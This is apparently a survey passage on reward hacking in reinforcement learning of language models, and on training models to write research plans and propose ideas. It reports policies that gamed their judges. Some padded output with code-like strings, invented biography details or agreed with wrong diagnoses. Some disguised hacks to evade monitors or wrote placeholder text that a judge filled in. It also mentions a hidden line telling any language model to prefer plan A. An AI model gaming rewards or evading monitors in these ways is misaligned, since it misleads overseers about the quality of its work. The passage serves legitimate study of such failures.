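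*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, reports a patch that did work. In training runs on search tasks, an agent learned to fill its output with complicated code-like strings until the judge passed wrong answers. Adding a general style check stopped the exploit, but only after someone had noticed the strings.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) use a simulator to predict when hacking will take over. It sorts attempts at coding problems into correct, hacking and other, and learns from a few small training runs how these shares change. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6B model, they predicted the step at which half of a 4B model's attempts would be hacks, with a median error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of the 4B model had an error of 23.5%. They also used the simulator to choose problem orders that allowed 96.6% more training before hacking took over, which real runs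 confirmed. Collecting the data for these tests took about 9,000 GPU hours.

Both methods need a detector for each exploit. A program can recognise an answer consisting only of "Thought process:" or a rewritten coding test, but not a misleading summary of the literature.

### Monitors that act during training

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* tested monitors on a 4B model in three settings with known loopholes. These were coding, the biography task in which the policy learned to invent details, and a task whose reward gave half marks for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The monitor was either a language model that read the answers or a probe, a small classifier run on the policy's internal activations. When the monitor flagged an attempt, the program cut the reward or discarded the attempt.

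Simple monitors failed to prevent hacking. In the coding setting, most monitored runs still ended in hacking, partly because the policy learned to make its hacks look harmless. A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked during training. Simulated monitors that made random errors and were 70% or 90% accurate did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. Four language models also scored about the same before training, but the more capable ones generally held up better once the policy began adapting to them.

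Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but increased the policy's incentive to evade the monitor. At the strongest setting, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers. Discarding flagged attempts kept the policy from changing its activations in ways that evaded the probe. Easier problems also reduced hacking, as Lyu and colleagues' results would suggest. Without any monitor, 60% of runs hacked on the easy problem set, compared with 100% on the hard one.

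Combining these lessons worked much better. Using a stronger language model as monitor, a lower flagging threshold and easier problems reduced hacking by 23.2 percentage points in the medical setting, with no loss of performance, and by 86.2 points in the biography setting. The improved probe reduced medical hacking by 22.4 points and lowered performance by 1.2 points, but it reduced biography hacking by only 9 points.

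The researchers ran each experiment ten times and measured hacking from the known loopholes instead of the monitor's verdicts, so hacks the monitor missed were still counted. They concluded that no method fully removed hacking without affecting performance. Developers who don't know the loophole in advance would find it harder to set the threshold or to tell whether the monitor was working.

### Errors that judges share

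Most of these defences rely on one model to detect what another missed. In the coding experiments, however, the policy found weaknesses shared by the monitor it trained against and three language models that played no part in training. The monitor lost 43% of its accuracy on the policy's hacks, and the other three lost 30% to 34%.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges fail together. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. The number of independent judges they are worth is

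$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{3}{1+2\times 0.56} \approx 1.4$$

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation. Judges from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. Adding five weaker open models to six frontier judges doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three frontier judges alone.

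In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if the judges were independent. A different type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of those apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters.

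If a rubric's author leaves out a requirement and the stronger judge doesn't know it matters, the training score and the check score can rise together while the answers get worse, so the divergence that *Rubric Dropout* uses to detect hacking would not appear. Qin and colleagues found such a mistake in one of their own certificates, which accepted a confident "no" to a question about vitamin D and mortality although the evidence was insufficient. They also found that some of their "honest" reference answers violated the certificates, after GPT-5.6 Sol rejected three that the other two checkers had accepted.

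Some errors shared by judges are harmless. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4B policy on tasks with rules written as executable code, so a program could score every attempt exactly. The policy itself learned from one of seven deliberately weakened checkers. Checkers that made mistakes but still ranked the attempts correctly, including a language model judge, did no harm. No program can rank research reports exactly, so finding a requirement that every judge has missed takes a subject expert or an experiment that contradicts the report.

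## Can models be trained to write better research plans?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write research plans that experts prefer, but nobody has carried out those plans to see whether they work better. In the main study, machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons, but found them less practical. The training rubrics came from published papers, so they may partly reward plans for resembling one team's solution to the problem.

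### Turning a paper into a training task

A research plan describes the methods and experiments a researcher would use to reach a goal. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues trained models to write plans for goals that a person chooses. The models don't search or run code, so they aren't research agents in the full sense.

Training needs thousands of goals and a way to score plans for each, which the team extracted from published papers. Llama-4-Maverick, an open model, read each paper and described up to three new ideas in it. It then wrote a goal for each idea, setting out the problem as the researchers had faced it, and added 15 criteria for a good plan and a reference solution summarising what they did. Claude Sonnet 4 cut the criteria to ten and kept the best goal from each paper. The main training set has 6,872 goals from papers at two machine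 learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. Two other sets use medical papers and preprints from eight subjects, including physics and economics.

One test goal concerns the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. People wrote this documentation for other people, and it is often inconsistent, incomplete or wrong. The model has to design a system that improves it by learning from how language models actually use the tools. The system must be fully automated, work for a large number of tools, and keep up as the tools change. The rubric's ten criteria include these five:

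- The system needs no manual work.
- It can handle many tools without using much more computing power.
- It learns by trial and error, as people do with a new tool.
- It has some way of making sure that it tries a wide variety of uses.
- It decides when to stop editing by comparing successive versions of the documentation.

The goal already includes the requirements about manual work and scale, but not trial and error, variety or a stopping rule. Those criteria probably come from *From Exploration to Mastery* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), whose method, DRAFT, improves tool documentation in much this way. According to *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025), DRAFT tries each tool on typical uses, edge cases, errors and extreme parameter values to find gaps in the documentation.

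### The judge and the length cap

The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3-30B. It receives the rubric and the reference solution, while the policy receives only the goal. Checking a plan against a rubric is easier than writing the plan, so a model can usefully grade plans written by a later version of itself.

The judge first lists the plan's weaknesses. The team added this step because open models graded too leniently without it. For each criterion, the judge then checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines. The plan should:

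1. cover everything in the criterion;
2. explain in detail how to do it;
3. have no overlooked flaws;
4. justify its choices;
5. avoid needless cost and effort;
6. raise no ethical problems;
7. agree with the rest of the plan.

A criterion counts as satisfied only if the judge finds no violation of any guideline. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\text{criteria satisfied}}{\text{criteria in the rubric}} - P$$

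where *P* is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required markers around it, and 0 otherwise. A plan that satisfies four of ten criteria earns 0.4, but the same plan at 800 words earns −0.6. The team introduced this cap because plans grew much longer in early experiments, a common effect of rubric rewards. The policy can still reason for as long as it likes before writing the plan.

### What the experts preferred

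Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare plans a model wrote before and after training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 test goals, each spending about 45 minutes per comparison, for a total of 225 hours. After catching one annotator using a language model in a pilot, the team hid white text in the instructions, such as a line telling any language model to prefer plan A.

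| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the goal's requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which investigates the problem more soundly? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps? | 36.4% |

The experts also scored each plan out of 10, and the mean rose from 7.31 to 7.89. A score of 8 describes a clear plan with only minor mistakes that a researcher could mostly follow. The original plans were already close to this, so the improvement is modest.

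All three experts agreed on 33 goals and preferred the trained model's plan on 31 of them. This adds little to the 70% figure. If each expert independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained plan on every goal, all three would prefer it on about 34 goals and reject it on about three. The agreement therefore gives no sign that the trained plans were clearly better on a particular group of goals.

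The experts' comments help explain the low marks for clarity and feasibility. They found that the original model's plans were simpler but were often vague or broke the goal's constraints, while the trained model's plans were more rigorous but more complicated. On the documentation goal, for example, the trained model proposed a separate software agent for every tool, a graph of relationships between tools, and live experiments that send 5% of calls to the new documentation. The original model's plan was also fairly complicated, but it only analysed logs of past tool use, while the trained model's plan had an agent try the tools.

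Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trained plan met six of the ten criteria, up from four for the original plan, and GPT-5 judged that it met five, up from two. Both models found that the trained plan failed the scale criterion because running so many components for each tool would be expensive.

A 2026 revision of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds a comparison with xAI's Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model. Experts preferred the trained model's plans for 59.6% of goals.

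### How far the model judges agreed with the experts

The expert study covered only machine learning, and the team ran it once, at the end. They used language models to judge everything else. To test how well such models can replace human judges, they had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 compare the same 100 pairs of plans.

The majority of the three models picked the same plan as the majority of the experts 69.2% of the time. Because both groups usually preferred the trained model, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

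$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_c* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The reported kappa of 0.297 implies a chance agreement of about 56% and means the three models achieved less than a third of the possible improvement over chance.

GPT-5 had a kappa of 0.44 with the experts, and Gemini had 0.27. Claude agreed with the experts exactly half the time, for a kappa of 0.08. This matters because Claude was used to score all the ablations and to decide when to stop each training run.

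Claude did that work by marking rubrics rather than choosing between plans, but the models and the experts disagreed about rubrics too. The majority of the models agreed with the experts on 96.8% of the criteria that the experts judged a trained plan to fail, but on only 34.9% of those they judged it to satisfy. The experts found that the trained plans satisfied 79.8% of the criteria and the original plans 73.8%, while the three models' scores on the full set of test goals were between 18% and 41%. The experts may have been too generous, as Goel and colleagues suspect, or the models may have required more detail than fits in 750 words. Either way, the scores are useful for comparing models but don't show how good a plan is.

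### Gains in medicine and other sciences

The team trained separate copies of Qwen3-30B on the three sets of papers and tested them on all three kinds of goal. The table shows the share of criteria satisfied, averaged over the three judges' published scores.

| Model | Machine learning goals | arXiv goals | Medical goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-30B | 25.6 | 27.3 | 39.6 |
| Trained on machine learning papers | 31.4 | 31.2 | 41.2 |
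| Trained on medical papers | 29.8 | 32.1 | 45.0 |
| Grok-4-Thinking | 30.5 | 30.9 | 41.9 |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 46.5 | 49.7 | 59.0 |

Training on medical papers improved plans for machine learning goals by about 15% in relative terms, so the model learned much that wasn't specific to medicine. The model trained on machine learning papers gained only about 4% on medical goals. On the arXiv goals, both models beat the one trained on arXiv preprints, which scored 30.6. Goel and colleagues suggest that preprints make poorer training material because they haven't passed peer review.

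Most of the arXiv test papers came out after the models in the study, so the gains there can't come from remembering the papers. The model may have learned general good practice, such as adding controls and explaining each step, or it may have learned a style that leads language-model graders to mark criteria as satisfied.

When the same judges compared whole plans without a rubric, they disagreed outside machine learning. Gemini preferred the trained model's plans on 64.8% of arXiv goals and 69.1% of medical goals, and GPT-5 preferred them on 55.9% and 60.7%, but Claude preferred them on only 29.3% and 28.5%. Claude's preferences are a poor predictor of experts' preferences in machine learning. But no experts compared the plans in these other fields, so the evidence for improvement there is much weaker than the rubric scores suggest.

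### Imitation failed

For most ablations, the team used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and had Claude grade its plans on a validation set. The original model's plans satisfied 12.0% of the criteria. Training it to imitate the reference solutions lowered this to 3.4%, even though the solutions scored 24.1%. The imitating model picked up surface features, such as opening with the same word, and stopped following requirements stated in the goal. The usual measure of success in imitation training, how well the model predicts unseen reference solutions, improved a great deal even as the plans got worse.

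Imitation was the most productive training stage for DR Tulu, which learned from complete trajectories. Here the model imitated only finished summaries, which left out many of the authors' details and reasons and did not show how to arrive at a plan.

Reinforcement learning worked much better, and a stronger judge helped somewhat. With a 4B judge, the score reached 21.7%, or 20.0% if the judge couldn't see the reference solution. With a 30B judge, it reached 23.3%. Removing the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point raised this to 29.7%. Goel and colleagues read the resulting plans and saw no obvious reward hacking. Without Claude's filtering of the training goals, the score was nearly the same, at 28.8%.

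Both parts of the grading scheme seem necessary. Training on only the seven general guidelines gave 20.9%, and training on only the paper's own criteria gave 19.8%. Claude's test combined the two, which favours a policy trained on both, so the team also had model judges compare whole plans. The judges preferred the policy trained on the full scheme to the one trained on general guidelines in 63.4% of cases, but found its plans more feasible in only 16.2%. Criteria taken from papers appear to make plans more complete by adding work.

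The method also improved models from other companies. Google's Gemma-3-4B went from 12.0% to 16.7% and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from 4.9% to 18.5%. Both were poor, lenient graders, so the team used Qwen3-30B to grade them.

### Step 120

During the main training run, Claude periodically graded plans using the same rubrics as the judge that scored the policy in training. Both sets of scores rose at first. After about step 120, the training judge's scores kept rising, but Claude's no longer rose with them. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which Goel and colleagues think may have inflated the weaker judge's scores. They used the model from step 100 for their main results.

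The plans got worse on cost and effort, but the policy's judge couldn't detect it. The judge scored the plans as increasingly efficient, while Claude scored them as less and less so. The experts' feasibility judgments support Claude's scores, although the experts and Claude disagreed elsewhere. The experts read plans from step 100, so stopping early limited the exploitation but didn't prevent the extra complexity.

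The word cap stopped the policy from writing longer plans, but it could still pack more components into 750 words. Telling it not to praise its own work also had limited effect. On the documentation goal, the trained policy's plan ends with a paragraph calling the system automated, scalable and adaptive, despite this instruction. The original plan also ends with self-praise, though less of it, so this example doesn't show that training made the habit worse.

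The warning here came from using a stronger model as the judge. A company training the most capable model available would have no stronger model to use, and Goel and colleagues say it would need human experts instead.

### Can paraphrase earn the reward?

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, object that rubrics like these partly repeat the question. If a goal asks for an automated system and a criterion requires one, a model can gain credit by restating the goal. To measure this, they gave the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash each question with its criteria and asked which criteria followed directly from the question. It identified 31.3% of the criteria in Goel and colleagues' machine learning set, 34.1% in their arXiv set and 11.9% in HealthBench.

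The overlap is real, but it affects the reward less than the objection implies. Goel and colleagues' judge marks a criterion as unmet if the plan mentions it without explaining how to meet it, so a paraphrase of the goal earns credit only when the judge makes a mistake. Criteria that repeat the goal are also useful, because experts complained that the original plans ignored explicit constraints. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether paraphrased goals earn reward under this scheme.

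Their remedy is to take the question and the criteria from different parts of the paper. A model sorts each paper's content into the research goal, background, method and experimental design, leaving out numerical results. The question comes only from the goal and background, and the reference answer only from the method and experiments. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then writes one set of criteria from the question alone and another from the question and answer together, merges them, and keeps the ten that matter most for the published solution. About 64% of the final criteria concern the method and 36% the experiments.

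The resulting 20,000 tasks come from computer science, physics and economics, and 3.7% of their criteria follow directly from the question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash both wrote the criteria and measured the overlap, so the same contrast might not show up with a different model.

### Training with the rubric twice

Wang and colleagues use each rubric in two stages. The first is on-policy self-distillation, in which the policy writes a plan without seeing the rubric. A copy of the model that can see the rubric then computes the probability of each possible next word at every point in the plan, and training moves the policy's probabilities toward the copy's. This gives the policy guidance on every word instead of one score for the whole plan. The second stage is GRPO, with 70% of the reward from the paper's criteria and 30% from the seven general guidelines that Goel and colleagues used. The judge is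 a frozen copy of the starting model, as in their method, except that a 4B model grades the 1.7B one.

The table gives the average score on five benchmarks, including Goel and colleagues' machine learning goals, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the grader.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 29.7 | 33.7 |
| Imitation of reference answers | 23.1 | 30.3 | 32.8 |
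| Self-distillation only | 25.3 | 32.1 | 35.8 |
| GRPO only | 22.5 | 31.8 | 35.9 |
| Self-distillation, then GRPO | 27.8 | 34.8 | 38.6 |

Using both stages together gave the best score on every benchmark at every size, and reversing their order lowered the score by one to two points. Imitation again did little, though it wasn't as harmful as in Goel and colleagues' test.

On Goel and colleagues' planning goals, Wang and colleagues' 8B model scored 23.5, against 54.5 for the far larger Kimi K2.6. Wang and colleagues highlight that their model beat Kimi by 73.5 to 73.2 on ResearchQA, but that benchmark tests answers to scholarly questions, not plans.

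To isolate the effect of their data, they trained two copies of the 1.7B model by self-distillation, one on their tasks and one on RubricHub Science, an existing set of science questions with rubrics. For each of 685 goals, a panel of models picked the best of three plans, one from each copy and one from the untrained model. The copy trained on their tasks won 58.1% of the time, the RubricHub copy 28.2% and the untrained model 13.7%.

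This result shows that the new tasks are better training material for planning than RubricHub, but not that separating the question from the criteria was the reason, because the two sets differ in many other ways. Wang and colleagues report neither of the most informative tests, which would be to train on Goel and colleagues' data with the same recipe or to rebuild the new tasks without the separation.

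The separation also didn't stop reward hacking. The panel compared the 1.7B model's plans with the untrained model's, and adding GRPO after self-distillation changed the results as follows.

| Question | Win rate after self-distillation | Win rate after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 73.6% | 68.2% |
| Novel insight | 63.2% | 80.0% |
| Meeting the goal | 66.0% | 71.1% |
| Scientific soundness | 72.0% | 62.1% |
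| Quality of execution | 71.9% | 66.3% |

The rubric score on the same goals rose from 6.8 to 8.4 during this stage, even though the plans got worse overall. Wang and colleagues say the model wrote longer plans to match more criteria. Their reward has no length penalty. They also note that most of their criteria concern the method, which may be why novelty improved while soundness got worse.

### A sound plan or the published one?

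Even a criterion that doesn't repeat the question may describe only one of several good solutions. An example is the criterion about when to stop editing documentation. The trained model's plan accepts an edit only if it improves two measures by more than 10%, and keeps it only if a live experiment shows a significant benefit. This is a reasonable guard against endless or harmful editing, but Claude failed the plan on this criterion because the rubric required comparing successive versions of the documentation and the plan didn't. GPT-5 failed it too. The goal also asks for documentation that keeps changing as tools evolve, so a researcher could reasonably do without a fixed stopping rule.

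Goel and colleagues tell their judge that a plan may make different design choices from the reference solution if it justifies them. Wang and colleagues instead tell theirs to fail a plan that lacks specific technical details in the reference answer, which pushes the policy closer to the published method.

Other results suggest that resemblance accounts for only a small part of the reward. Summaries of the published plans satisfied 24.1% of the criteria, even though the model that wrote them had both the paper and the rubric. The trained 4B model never saw either and reached 29.7%. The summaries probably scored lower because they were vague and the judge rewards detailed plans, since so small a model is unlikely to plan better than researchers who publish at conferences.

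An ablation by Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained the 1.7B model once with rubrics written from the question alone and once with rubrics whose writer also saw the published answer. The model trained on question-only rubrics scored 13.2 on a test of proposed methods and 10.2 on a test of experimental design, and the other scored 12.3 and 9.3, even though the tests' own rubrics came from published papers. The differences are small and come from single runs, but showing the rubric writer the published answer had no visible benefit.

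The experts' ratings give a rough idea of how much of its score a sound but unusual plan would lose. The experts judged 84% of the criteria to be at least necessary for a good plan, some almost by definition because they restate the goal. A good plan could leave out the other 16%, or between one and two criteria in each rubric of ten. Losing 0.1 or 0.2 would matter little in an absolute grade, but GRPO compares plans for the same goal with one another, and a gap of that size could be enough to make training favour a more conventional plan.

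Researchers could measure whether the rubrics reward resemblance to the source paper's method by finding pairs of papers that solved the same problem with different methods and scoring each paper's plan with the other's rubric. If the plans scored much lower under the other paper's rubric than under their own, the rubrics would be rewarding resemblance.

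## Can models be trained to propose ideas worth pursuing?

Training can make a language model propose research ideas that other models rate much more highly. In three small studies, human researchers also tended to prefer the trained models' ideas, by narrower margins. There is very little evidence on whether the ideas work. Only one project described here carried out any of its model's proposals, two in total.

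Goel and colleagues could grade research plans because each goal came from a paper that had already achieved it. There is no reference solution for choosing what to work on, so researchers have looked for other signs of a good idea, mainly predicted citations, resemblance to other papers, and ratings from individual researchers.

### Predicting which work will succeed

Tong and colleagues trained a model, Scientific Judge, to predict which of two papers was cited more. They used it to reward a second model, Scientific Thinker, for the ideas it proposed.

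Raw citation counts favour older papers and crowded fields, so the two papers in each training pair come from the same narrow subject category and about the same date. The more-cited paper must lead by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, reasons about them, and chooses the one it predicts is more cited. In GRPO training, it receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. Physics accounts for 83% of the 720,000 pairs.

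The table gives the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter judge. An answer counts as correct only if the judge picks the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New papers from the training years | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Papers from 2025, after the training years | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Physics, when trained only on computer science | 64.4 | 70.9 |
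| Mathematics, when trained only on computer science | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Biology preprints | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| Peer-review scores at ICLR | 76.8 | 88.5 |

Accuracy still rose from 69.6% to 81.4% on 194 pairs of papers that appeared after the original model's release, so memory can't explain that gain.

All of these tests use pairs with wide gaps. In the first, the more-cited paper has at least twice as many citations and at least 32 more. The ICLR pairs come from the highest- and lowest-rated tenths of submissions, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The judge can evidently separate strong papers from weak ones, but a researcher usually has to choose among several decent ideas.

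Famous names also attract citations. In one example, the judge correctly predicted that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 would be cited more than a paper about a small information-extraction tool, partly because of Google's brand. Tong and colleagues therefore built one test from pairs of papers linked to the same academic and another from pairs on closely matched topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so the judge learned more than which names and topics are popular.

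A more direct test of an idea is whether it works. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of published methods from public leaderboards and trained an 8B model to predict which method in each pair had scored higher on a given benchmark. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers alone gave 77.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct predictions gave a lower 71.35%, but that version also explains its choices. Reinforcement learning alone had led to reward hacking and unfinished reasoning, so the team first trained the model to imitate examples of good reasoning.

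These labels come from measured results, so they are much better evidence of whether a method works than citations are. The forecaster doesn't generate ideas, though, and nobody judged the novelty of the methods it compared. Leaderboards also omit most failed ideas, which a useful filter would have to recognise.

### From judging ideas to proposing them

Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. During training it proposes eight ideas for each paper, and Scientific Judge compares every pair. The reward for an idea is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. Every win is another idea's loss, so the average reward in a group is always 0.5, and the developers need an outside comparison to tell whether the ideas are improving.

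Tong and colleagues had three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, vote on which of two ideas would receive more citations. The trained 30B model's ideas beat the untrained model's on 81.5% of 200 test papers from the same months as the training data and on 83.0% of 200 later papers. With training, the model's average win rate against ideas from the three voting models rose from 30.3% to 54.2%. Nobody scored the ideas for novelty or carried any of them out.

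Less than half of this gain comes from citations. In a control experiment, Tong and colleagues replaced Scientific Judge with the small model it was built from, which had no citation training. The 30B policy trained this way won 73.0% of comparisons on the first set of papers and 70.5% on the second. Citation training added 8.5 and 12.5 points, respectively. Optimising ideas to score well with almost any language model may make other language models prefer them.

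Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) object in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* that Tong and colleagues' pairs contain papers with different goals, so a judge trained on them may respond to a fashionable topic or to how an abstract words its results. The matched-topic test partly answers this objection, but Kale and colleagues' reward model avoids the problem by scoring each idea together with its intended goal.

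The dataset covers over 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024. A language model extracted each paper's goal and central idea, without the results, and the papers were sorted into five classes by average citations per year. A five-year-old paper with 60 citations averages 12 a year and falls in the middle class, and the top class starts at 40 a year. The 8-billion-parameter reward model predicted the right class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and 20% for guessing. The idea generator's reward rises from 0 to 5 with the predicted class. Because the reward has only five possible values and each group has only four ideas, all the ideas in many groups probably get the same reward, which provides no learning signal.

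Kale and colleagues trained the reward model and the generator on separate halves of the papers. They used three GPT models as graders so that the generator would not be graded by the reward model that had trained it. For each of 7,472 goals, a grader received the generated idea and the published paper's idea and judged whether the generated one was impactful by comparison. The table shows the percentage of generated ideas judged impactful.

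| Grader | Untrained model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 27.3 | 50.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6 | 59.5 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 19.9 |
| Majority of the three | 30.7 | 26.6 | 51.7 |

All three graders preferred the final model, but their pass rates differed greatly. GPT-5.1 passed so few ideas that the majority vote is close to GPT-4o's own verdict. GPT-4o's judgments of impact are also questionable, since it predicted the citation class correctly only 23.9% of the time.

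Kale and colleagues also report scores weighted by how often researchers had cited the published idea, but these figures can't be right. The trained model's reported score is 0.763, whereas the stated formula and the number of ideas that passed would give at least 0.93, even if all of those ideas had been matched with the least-cited papers. The unweighted percentages are safer to rely on. As in Tong and colleagues' study, nobody scored novelty separately or tried out any of the ideas.

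### What the model judges reward

The trained models often describe results for ideas that haven't been tested. In response to a paper on financial reasoning, Scientific Thinker proposed MarketFlow, a system that would learn continuously from live market data. Its abstract claims that MarketFlow "reduces reasoning errors compared to static models", although the system did not exist. The untrained model made similar claims, so training didn't introduce the problem, but a judge trained on abstracts of finished papers isn't taught to discount such claims. One of the voting models also preferred a Scientific Thinker proposal partly because it was "better-branded".

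Kale and colleagues removed results from the ideas they used for training, but their trained model's idea for detecting fake faces still includes a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks. The idea also names several components, including a "Multi-modal Input Processor", while the untrained model described the same kind of pipeline in general terms. The extra detail would help someone carry out the idea and may be why graders preferred it, but a detailed idea can still fail.

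*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds safeguards against this kind of writing into its reward. Before an idea is scored, a model rewrites it in neutral language so that persuasive wording doesn't raise the score. A second model deducts points for five faults, including presenting expected outcomes as established results, repeating existing work, and proposing a study that would be hard to carry out.

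Gu and colleagues mainly aimed to train an idea generator for one particular researcher. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated the same 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 real research requests. The team trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores, then used each reward model to train a separate 8B policy.

Language models' preferences can differ widely from people's. The reward model trained on the second PhD researcher's ratings ordered 80% of that researcher's test pairs correctly, and the one trained on the first researcher's ratings ordered 75% correctly. Reward models trained on ratings by GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 ordered 62%, 53% and 46% correctly. The language models' preferences were much closer to one another's. The reward model trained on Haiku's ratings correctly predicted 91% of Gemini's preferences, almost as many as the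 one trained on Gemini's own ratings.

Two researchers are too few to represent their profession. The language models also scored each idea on seven measures, while the researchers gave a single overall rating, which may account for some of the difference. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that ideas that win votes from three language models would persuade the same proportion of scientists.

### Rewarding agreement with published papers

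*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri et al., 2026) trains a compressed 14B model to propose an idea for a research question taken from a paper accepted at ICLR or NeurIPS. The idea earns 1 if it matches that paper's core method and 0 otherwise. Salimi et al. chose this over asking a judge whether the idea is good because they reason that language models detect similarity more reliably than novelty.

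During development, the policy learned to exploit even this simpler judgement by writing placeholder phrases such as "... the answer part ..." where the idea should have been. The judge could see the published abstract, so it filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, concluded that the completed idea matched the paper, and awarded the point.

Salimi and colleagues tried more than 50 judging prompts and settled on a debate. Two copies of GPT-OSS-120B break the idea and the paper into their technical parts and argue about whether the two match, and a third copy decides. On 177 examples labelled by seven experts, every idea the panel accepted was a real match, compared with 85% for a single judge. The panel also missed 70% of the real matches. These misses slow learning, but a policy can't exploit them to earn undeserved reward.

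The perfect score is less reliable than it looks because the panel could have accepted at most about 53 of the 177 examples, too few to rule out an error rate of around 5%. The team also used the same examples to choose the prompts, and a policy in training can produce ideas unlike any of the examples.

A more basic difficulty is that a research question can have many good answers. One of the questions is how to automate and accelerate the generation of novel research ideas. Its source paper proposes a system that repeatedly criticises and refines ideas using a knowledge graph, so a different but equally promising approach would score 0. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may favour ideas that resemble well-known work.

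*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser standard, under which a proposal only has to match one later paper. The model reads a research question and up to five earlier papers, then writes a proposal. A program finds the ten most similar papers from the following year's conferences, and GPT-4.1-mini rates how well the proposal matches each. The highest rating becomes the score, so an unusual approach can score well if at least one other team pursued it.

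Wang and colleagues used this score only for testing. They trained the model by supervised fine-tuning on proposals and reasoning that a language model had reconstructed from 2024 papers. This raised the 14B model's score from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100, meaning its proposals moved closer to what researchers did next. The team notes that this measure favours mainstream directions over original ones.

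### What human researchers preferred

Salimi and colleagues asked AI experts to score, from 1 to 5, ideas for 30 open questions that PhD candidates had supplied from their own work.

| Model | Novelty | Feasibility | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.83 | 3.29 | 2.93 |
| Trained by imitation | 3.11 | 2.82 | 2.94 |
| Trained with the debate reward | 3.43 | 3.13 | 3.38 |

This is the only result here in which human experts scored novelty, and they rated the trained model clearly higher. However, the trained model wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it rated most novel, while the untrained model seems to have had one attempt. Most of the novelty gain remained without this selection, according to separate scores from a language model. Nobody carried out these ideas. Salimi and colleagues describe the trained model's ideas as more feasible, but the experts rated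 the untrained model's ideas higher on feasibility. Experts also found Goel and colleagues' trained plans less feasible, so rewards based on published papers may encourage ambitious ideas without teaching models what a research team can manage.

Wang and colleagues had three graduate students with reviewing experience compare each of 120 pairs of proposals for soundness, excitement and overall quality, but not novelty. The students preferred the trained model's proposals to those of the same model with only a prompt. Against proposals derived from published papers, the trained model's proposals won 25 comparisons, tied 10 and lost 25. Both kinds of proposal followed the same fixed format, so the students were not comparing the model's work with full papers. All three students gave the same verdict on at most 12% of these pairs.

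The team then had a coding agent carry out two of the trained model's high-scoring proposals, with minor human help. One was a prompting method that tries several styles of reasoning and chooses an answer by agreement among them. It raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 4.17% over the baselines. The other was a way of combining several specialised models into one, which also improved on existing methods. These results show that the model can propose something that works, but not how often it does or whether lower-scoring proposals would have done just as well, since the test covered only two proposals, both chosen for their high scores.

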